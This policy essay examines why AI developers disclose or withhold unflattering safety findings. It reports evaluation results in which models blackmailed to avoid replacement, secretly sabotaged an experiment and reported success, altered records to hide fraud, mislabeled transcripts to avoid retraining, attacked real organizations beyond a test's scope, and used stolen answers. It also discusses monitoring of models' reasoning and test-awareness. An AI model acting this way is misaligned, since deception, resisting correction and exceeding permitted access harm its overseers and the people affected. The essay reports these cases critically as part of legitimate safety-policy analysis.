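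A fair test can still single out one developer if its model does behave worse. That developer is then penalized for its model's behavior rather than for disclosing it, which is harder to object to.

### Blackmail by 16 models

Anthropic published a comparison of this kind in June 2025, about a month after the Claude Opus 4 card. Its researchers tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek in a scenario much like the original blackmail test. Across 100 runs per model, the blackmail rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

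This time the headlines were about the industry. TechCrunch wrote that most AI models, not just Claude, would resort to blackmail, and Fortune referred to "leading AI models". Both headlines mentioned Anthropic as the company behind the study. Claude had tied for the worst result, so Anthropic benefited from having rival models in the study, not from Claude's score. Two headlines don't show what most people read, and the story about Claude had already been circulating for a month. Anthropic might have avoided much of that earlier attention by testing its rivals' models before it published the card, although the public would then have waited longer to learn about Claude.

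The study also showed how hard it is to give every model the same test. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers wrote an adapted version for them. On that version, o3 chose blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. These low rates could mean the two models were better behaved, or that the adapted version was less provocative.

### How the choice of test decides who looks worst

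A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from six developers in new scenarios. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic, and the project was part of the company's fellowship program. An AI auditor ran the longer scenarios 20 times per model, and GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, classified what happened.

In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company, and its managers have overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, let the training run finish, and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

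In another scenario, a founder closing his startup wants to keep investors from finding out about a $35,000 payment to himself. Lynch and colleagues counted how often each model altered company records in a way that could conceal evidence.

They also asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order for ethical reasons. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the instructions said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way. Many Claude models gave the wrong label. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the instructions instead said that the wrong label would discourage refusals.

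The table shows the results for five of the models.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Altered records to hide the payment | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 runs | 6 of 20 runs | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 1 of 20 runs | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 13 of 20 runs | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | None | 20 of 20 runs | 12.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 runs | 17 of 20 runs | 14.4% |

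A journalist could write a story about Google from the first column, DeepSeek from the second, or Anthropic from the third. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. Twenty runs are too few, since a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time. The researchers were also looking for failures, and they refined each scenario by watching how a few models reacted. A model they watched less closely may have done well only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it misbehave.

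The researchers developed the sabotage scenario using Claude Opus 4.5 as well as Gemini, and they chose grading transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, which put Anthropic's own products in the worst light. Embarrassing Anthropic's models too makes the tests more believable, though Google might reasonably ask why a project supported by a competitor opened with Gemini's sabotage. The researchers also published all 500 transcripts from the sabotage and fraud tests, so Google can check the classifications.

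Models also differ in how often they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test, while no model from outside Google did so more than twice. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion made little visible difference here. It seemed to matter much more in the 2025 study, where Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A comparison can therefore favor whichever model is best at spotting tests.

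Once developers know about a test, they can also train their models to pass it. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. Claude would probably look good in a rerun today beside rivals whose developers had focused less on those scenarios, and readers couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic had fixed the underlying tendency or only its best-known example. New scenarios avoid this problem but make results hard to compare from year to year.

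### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published their findings in August. Each company chose its own tests, so this was more an exchange of reviews than a common test.

Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including planning terrorist attacks. It also reported that o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude overall, and that almost every model from both companies showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted attempts to extract their hidden instructions well but did worse than o3 against some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models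 refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Neither company could keep unflattering findings about its own models out of its rival's report. Each had a motive to criticize its competitor harshly, but also a motive to be lenient because that competitor was reviewing its models at the same time. The published reports contain both criticism and praise, so neither motive seems to have dominated.

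The coverage was less balanced. TechCrunch led with an OpenAI co-founder's call for AI labs to test one another's models. The Guardian's headline said that ChatGPT had offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests. Those findings came from Anthropic's half of the exercise, and anyone who read only the headline would not have known that Claude had been tested too. OpenAI could at least point to GPT-5, which it had already released and described as better at resisting misuse.

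The companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it. In late July, about four weeks before the findings came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had violated its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing safety tests. Competitors can review each other only while both are willing. Researchers can run a one-sided study, like that of Lynch and colleagues, without a rival's agreement because they can use models already on sale, but they have no right to inspect the rival's unreleased models or internal records.

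### When one model stands out

A government evaluator has no competing product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers, some of which let it switch off filters that block hacking requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models on simulated computer networks in late July and gave them access to the open internet. Agents attacked real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 actions outside the test's intended scope.

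| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 crossed the line in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%, so the number of runs doesn't explain the gap. In the worst case, also from Mythos 5, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, invented identities to vouch for the code, and pressured a human maintainer, who refused to accept it.

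However, AISI had set out to compare two simulated networks, and the results are a weak basis for ranking models. Most of the 17 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not fully independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, and AISI's summary doesn't break these runs down by model.

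The clean record of the five other models is weak evidence of good behavior because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. If runs were independent, a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one-in-eight chance of completing nine runs without an incident. AISI did not name the five models in its summary, so people who read only the summary could not credit or suspect their developers.

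In a small sample of six headlines, the common test spread the blame more evenly than the results justified, and OpenAI fared worse from this than Anthropic. Only iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) named Anthropic alone. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* and Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* both put OpenAI first, although its model accounted for only two of the actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* named no developer. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) didn't either, though the line below the headline named both. Scientific American's headline was about "AI agents".

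Experts also treated the behavior as a general problem. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that because "labs have multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent such behavior, seeing it at several developers suggested it was hard to get rid of. Others blamed the testers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. AISI accepted part of the blame and said it would tighten its controls on internet access and watch tests as they ran.

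Anthropic was not penalized for candor in the usual sense here, because AISI discovered and announced the incident. But AISI could run this test only because Anthropic had given it access to Mythos 5, a restricted model, without the usual filters. A developer that refuses such access can't appear in a report like this one. If companies come to expect bad headlines when they cooperate with testers, they may give testers less access, which is harder for the public to notice than a less detailed system card.

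### Evaluators who don't need permission to publish

Companies can also let outsiders examine systems that the public can't use. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), notes that this access usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can considerably influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator that needs a company's consent to publish may never get to report the worst findings.

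METR, the evaluator that also investigates AI incidents, has negotiated more independence than that. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for a joint report on whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR also gave each company a private report. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, without seeking their approval.

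The companies could still limit what was published. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could have withdrawn partway through, and participants could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details were removed without a note.

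Anonymity gives a developer with a bad result some protection by shifting some of the suspicion onto its competitors. Suppose one of four companies has a finding with a severity of 100, the other three have 0, and readers know only that one of the four has the problem. They will expect a severity of 25 from each. The three companies without the problem then have a reason to say that the result wasn't theirs, and once they have all done so, everyone knows whose it was. Anonymity therefore works best when several participants share the problem or when all of them agree not to comment.

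Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

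METR's November 5 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed why that exception matters. METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

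Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since rivals would want details of how a company speeds up its research. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed another Anthropic report, which had only five redactions, and concluded that publishing the redacted passages would have hurt the company without telling the public much more about the risk. The November redactions are harder to accept on trust because they cover so much of the evidence.

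Anthropic's August report drew criticism despite its redactions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as substantial, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Readers of the public report alone could not have compared its wording with that estimate. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

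A month before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and the two organizations are too close socially. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but an evaluator without legal powers can still make concealment harder, as the dispute over "a factor of 2" showed.

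Even a demanding evaluator doesn't spread scrutiny if it examines companies one at a time. METR tested Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents in March 2026 and OpenAI's in October. Each test took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. Because the results came out seven months apart, neither company's vulnerabilities were reported alongside the other's. By early November, the list of updates on METR's website had six evaluations of Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring from that year, two of OpenAI's, and none devoted to Google, Meta or xAI. Anthropic received the most outside criticism in part because it had opened more of its work to review.

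### Developers that stay out

Nobody needs xAI's permission to test a model it sells, so Lynch and colleagues could include Grok 4.3 along with the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. But a developer can refuse to take part in tests of its unreleased models and internal systems or, under METR's rules for its joint report, leave after seeing where the results are heading. The companies with the worst problems have the most reason to refuse or leave. Scrutiny would then be shared only among the companies that remained.

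Evaluators could discourage developers from refusing or withdrawing by naming every developer they invited and every one that refused or withdrew. Skeptical readers would take a refusal as bad news, much as Grossman's buyers did when the apple seller said nothing. Journalists could ask the company for its reasons, which might be innocent, such as a staff shortage or security concerns. But an evaluator that relies on developers' goodwill for access may hesitate to publish such a list, since it hopes to persuade the same companies to take part next time.

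## Can developers agree on a minimum for system cards?

A disclosure floor is a minimum that every system card must meet, such as including the result of a particular test. Developers can agree on a floor themselves, or a law can impose one. Without such an agreement, a developer that turns down an outside evaluator breaks no promise, even if the test would have been in every system card under a floor. Frontier developers have signed several sets of voluntary commitments since 2023, but none sets a floor for unflattering findings.

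### What developers have promised to publish

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The reports were to include the companies' safety evaluations, the models' important limitations, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

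The companies did not define "significant", and their promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" means on the day of release, a developer need not report on a model slightly weaker than its rival's best. The word "public" excludes models that a company uses only internally. A company that never tested for deception had nothing to report about it. The companies also set no deadline. Transformer noted that some people read the promise as allowing a report after release, which would excuse Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

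Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks and to provide "public transparency" about how they apply them. They made an exception for anything that would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company decides for itself what is disproportionate. They did not promise a report on each model, and the focus on severe risks leaves out much of the behavior that embarrasses developers, such as sycophancy.

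The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with one another. It might be a natural place to negotiate a minimum for system cards, though members can share a finding with one another without disclosing it to the public.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is mainly about internal controls. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and have a board committee receive the reports. The signatories also agreed to ensure that their models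 do not hack into systems in unintended ways. This was the most embarrassing behavior of the year, but they agreed to report on it to their boards, not to the public.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei signed but stressed that it was only "a start". According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text, and Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing.

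The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

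The accord requires only the roadmap to be announced. An auditor could report a serious fault to the board without the public hearing of it. The accord could still make the fault harder to conceal, because more people would know about it and a court could demand the auditor's report.

### Standards for reporting a test

*AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, suggests that a lack of standardization may be making model and system cards less useful than they could be. Researchers have since written detailed standards for some kinds of tests. One of these, STREAM, covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

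Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test is meant to measure, how the test was built and graded, and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. The developer also reports the model's score, a comparison such as human experts' performance, and how the results led to a conclusion about risk. With this information, a reader can judge whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or an easy test. The proposal includes a three-page template.

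STREAM doesn't cover blackmail, deception or sycophancy, and no comparable standard for such behavior appears to be in general use. But many of STREAM's questions would apply equally well to these behaviors. If Anthropic had answered them about the blackmail test, readers of the Opus 4 card would know how many times the company ran the scenario.

*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the research organization GovAI, comes closer to a minimum for reporting on behavior. Some developers publish a model spec, which describes how they want their models to behave. The paper proposes that developers test the behaviors in their specs, include the results in system cards, and keep reporting after release. These tests can miss problems that appear only after very long use, like GPT-4o's weaker safeguards in long conversations. Each developer would also measure its models against its own rules,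 so one with a vague spec could report near-perfect adherence while one with a stricter spec reported many violations.

### What a floor for unflattering findings would need

To compare developers, readers need results from the same tests. But developers can train their models to pass tests that never change. The minimum could instead be a fixed list of the kinds of behavior to test, such as deceiving users, sabotaging work and evading monitoring, and an outside group could write new scenarios each year. Every developer would run the same new scenarios, along with a few old ones to show change over time.

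A card would also need to include the number of sessions in which the behavior could have occurred. Suppose one company reports five incidents in 10 million sessions and another reports two in 100,000. The first company has more incidents, but its rate is one-fortieth of the second's. If cards leave out the number of sessions, the company that monitors its models most closely is likely to look the worst, like the only carmaker that counts deaths in David Manheim's example.

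The test conditions matter just as much, so the developer would state which version of the model it tested, which tools and instructions the model had, whether the model had a harmless way to succeed, and how often it seemed to recognize the test. Journalists would find it harder to quote the percentage alone if the summary gave these conditions in the same sentence.

Finally, a minimum would need a publication deadline that companies could not reinterpret, such as 30 days after anyone outside the company can use the model. By then, the card would have an entry for every required test, even if the entry was "not run", so readers would know which companies had tested.

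### When a developer would keep its word

Suppose two rival developers have the same embarrassing result. If both publish it, each loses $10 million from bad press. If only one publishes, it loses that $10 million plus another $30 million because customers move to the rival. If both stay silent, each loses $20 million because the public distrusts the whole industry. Both would therefore be better off if both published.

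They could promise each other to do so. Let *p* be what a developer loses by breaking that promise, for example through public criticism. The table shows one developer's losses in millions of dollars, and the rival's choices look the same from its side.

| | Rival publishes | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes | 10 | 40 |
| Developer stays silent | *p* | 20 + *p* |

If *p* is below 10, the developer breaks its promise even if it is certain that its rival will publish. If *p* is between 10 and 20, it publishes only if it expects its rival to do the same. Above 20, it publishes whatever its rival does. An agreement that only assures each developer that the other will publish can therefore work when *p* is between 10 and 20, but it fails when the penalty for breaking the promise is below 10.

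The example assumes that shared silence hurts the companies more than shared candor does. If shared silence hurt each of them by less than 10, they would have no selfish reason to want a minimum, the same result as in the earlier model of self-sustaining expectations.

It also assumes that both developers have equally bad results. If one has a much worse result and would lose customers worth $30 million even when both publish, it keeps its promise only if *p* is above 40. A developer that already knows its model does badly on a test has good reason to keep that test out of the agreement. Developers may therefore find it easier to agree on tests that nobody has run yet, since none of them knows whose model will do worst.

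Someone must also be able to tell when a developer breaks the agreement. If a card omits a result and nobody can tell whether the developer ran the test, *p* is close to zero. The external auditors that companies are hiring under the accord could help by confirming publicly that each card includes every result the company has from the required tests. They could do this without publishing anything confidential.

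### A proposal on readable reasoning

The clearest current proposal for shared disclosure concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for misbehavior. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask frontier developers to report five things:

| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design |
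| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| Faithfulness | How well the reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer |
| Detection | What share of harmful behaviors the monitoring system misses |
| Uplift | How much better monitoring works when the monitor can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions |

They chose these from 21 candidates, which they scored on qualities such as how informative each was and whether outsiders could verify it. In judging how willing developers would be to adopt each, they considered trade secrets and existing reporting habits, but not how bad a poor result might look. This omission could matter most for detection, since the public would learn from a high figure that the company often fails to notice its models misbehaving.

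Davies and Bearman then checked what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully disclosed uplift and partly disclosed the other four indicators. OpenAI was the first to report uplift in a standard release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March. Developers can evidently adopt a rival's practice within months without a formal agreement, at least when the practice isn't very embarrassing.

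Developers have also published less welcome results. Anthropic raised concerns about how well people can monitor its most powerful models, and in September OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra. In October, Google wrote that Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning was still legible. OpenAI drew significant scrutiny, including questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. Google had less to fear by October because it would not be the only company with the problem. This fits the left column of the table, though Google's result also seems to have been milder.

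But the three companies define and test these qualities differently, so readers can't tell whose model is hardest to monitor. Davies and Bearman left the choice of tests to developers, partly to make the system harder to game, but this also lets each company choose a flattering method. Davies and Bearman want outside evaluators with deeper access to repeat the comparison, which would help if those evaluators used the same tests for everyone.

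Davies and Bearman also hope that shared figures will encourage developers to keep reasoning readable. Models that reason less in text could be more efficient, so a developer may hesitate to give up that advantage unless it knows its rivals are doing the same. The figures could provide that assurance. But if they showed that a leading rival's model had become much harder to monitor, other developers would see that the rival was no longer holding back and might do the same. OpenAI released Astra despite its own findings, and Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

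### Enforcement by public criticism

No court enforces voluntary commitments, so *p* depends largely on how much trouble critics can cause. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt work on developing the most powerful AI, organized the letter. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments.

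Google had called the first version of the model "experimental", although the public could already use it. The parliamentarians asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public has access to it, and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. Their request addressed the main weakness of the earlier promises. But it came about four months after Google had published the missing card, so the company could wait out the criticism without changing that release.

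The letter may have had some effect on later releases. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published both a model card and a separate safety report for it that month. But new European rules for general-purpose AI had taken effect that August, and they are at least as good an explanation.

Because critics can't see which findings a system card omits, a developer criticized for not publishing a card can respond with a short one that includes nothing embarrassing. If critics attack a company as harshly for publishing a bad result as for publishing no result, they raise the penalty in both rows of the table equally, and the company has no more reason to publish than before. Those who want developers to keep to a minimum standard need to criticize an unexplained gap noticeably more harshly than a disclosed bad result.

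### The risk of an antitrust suit

Talks about a minimum for system cards carry a legal risk because competitors would be agreeing on how to behave. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Amodei published an essay on September 12 calling for the industry to slow down together, and that leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day.

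The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their objection to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". An agreement to publish test results is easier to defend because it doesn't stop anyone from building or selling anything, and it gives customers more information. Agreeing to withhold information is much riskier. In 1986, the US Supreme Court upheld a finding against a group of dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatments were necessary.

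Some agreements on a minimum would still look suspicious. If developers agreed not to release a model until its report was complete, they would be agreeing to delay products, which is close to what the plaintiffs allege. The minimum could also become a limit if companies quietly agreed to publish nothing more. Developers could lower the risk by letting an independent body write the standard, each deciding separately whether to adopt it, and keeping launch dates and unpublished plans out of any joint meetings.

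Even a weak lawsuit gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep their companies out of such meetings. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Under the accord, which came 11 days after the suit, the signatories are to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The president's approval may make those meetings easier to defend in public, but it doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law.

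### Reports written in a hurry

A minimum can also make system cards worse. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* that companies are already in a great rush when they release a model. If a report has to be ready before launch, managers will press safety staff to finish it on time, even if quality suffers. The staff may then do the least work that meets each requirement. A company that would otherwise have published a full account of an odd result might also stop at the required entries.

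Greenblatt's other objection is that much of the danger comes from models that companies use internally before selling them, or never sell at all. Tying reports to public releases could lead people to treat unreleased models as safe. A minimum tied to releases would also leave out some of the most serious findings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking an internal test.

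He would prefer reports every quarter, or within a fixed period after each release, such as a month, with some coverage of powerful internal models. The delay would give staff time to check their explanations. Anthropic needed that time in July 2026, when it misjudged why Claude had attacked real systems. But the delay would also let a company make most of a model's early sales before publishing bad news.

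Developers could publish the required test results within days of a release and a fuller explanation in the next quarterly report. The quarterly report would cover every model in use, inside or outside the company, so a developer could not avoid reporting on a model by calling its release minor or experimental.

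## Do disclosure laws produce candor or boilerplate?

A disclosure law can bind developers that would never join a voluntary agreement, and it can fine those that break it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A law might spread that scrutiny, because if companies had to disclose their results, anyone who read one company's bad result could look up its rivals' results too.

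California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice after he vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reported in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the industry had not settled on transparency norms by itself. They recommended that companies publish information under clear standards set by policymakers, with independent checks on their claims.

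The argument for compelling disclosure works only if the law covers the findings that embarrass developers. Most current laws are about catastrophes, and much of the behavior that has embarrassed developers so far was not catastrophic.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

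California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. Staff of the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch", and Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law matched ten principles of AI governance only partially or vaguely.

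Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have followed it closely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, differs from California's law mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its new state office with the power to write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Legislators dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois kept audits in its SB 315, which begin in 2028.

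The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that commits them to sending the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The public gets summaries at most. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

| Law | What developers publish | What goes only to officials | Main deadlines | Largest fine |
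|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
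| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Much the same as California | Critical safety incidents; assessments of internal use | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

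The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example of two rival developers, only a penalty above $20 million made each publish regardless of what the other did. A single California fine would be far smaller, although the bad press from breaking a law might make up some of the difference. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue could cost Anthropic about $2 billion.

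### Would any of them have compelled the blackmail finding?

Anthropic published the blackmail result in May 2025, before any of these laws could have required it. Even if SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic could probably have left the result out.

Opus 4's threat to reveal a fictional engineer's affair would not have met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be extortion if a person did it, and this includes blackmail. But the risk must also threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion. The duty to report incidents would not have applied either, because it covers deception by a model only outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and Anthropic had built the scenario to see what Opus 4 would do when cornered.

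The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, so New York and Illinois probably would not have required Anthropic to disclose the finding either. An Illinois auditor might have found it while checking whether Anthropic followed its own framework, but that would not have made it public.

The European code comes closest. It lists loss of control over a model among the risks that developers must analyze, and it directs them to consider whether a model tends to resist changes to its goals. Blackmail to avoid replacement fits that description well, so a signatory that found it would have had good reason to report it to the AI Office. But the code doesn't specify this test, so a developer could have studied loss of control another way and missed the behavior. Even if the developer had reported the blackmail, the customers who were angry in May 2025 might have seen only a general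 summary.

This would have spared Anthropic most of the backlash, but left the public knowing no more about Claude than about its rivals.

The laws do more to ensure that companies publish reports than to ensure that the reports include every finding. SB 53 requires a report by the time a model is released, which should prevent delays like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it doesn't count a model as released if outsiders get it mainly to help develop or evaluate it, and a company might claim this exemption for an early version like the one Google called "experimental". SB 53 also requires reports only for new or substantially modified models, so OpenAI could argue, as it did about GPT-5.4 Pro, that a version using more computing power is the same model.

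### The Hugging Face break-in

Arnold and Llerena wrote their commentary shortly after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty under the state laws to report the attack.

The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe, and the attack injured nobody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception happened outside a test designed to produce it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

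Arnold and Llerena thought each part of this definition was open to dispute. The agents had used stolen answers to complete OpenAI's test, which looks like deception, but they might have been using every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to see whether its agents would attack a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy, because the attack caused limited financial damage and Arnold and Llerena considered it far from an event that could kill dozens of people.

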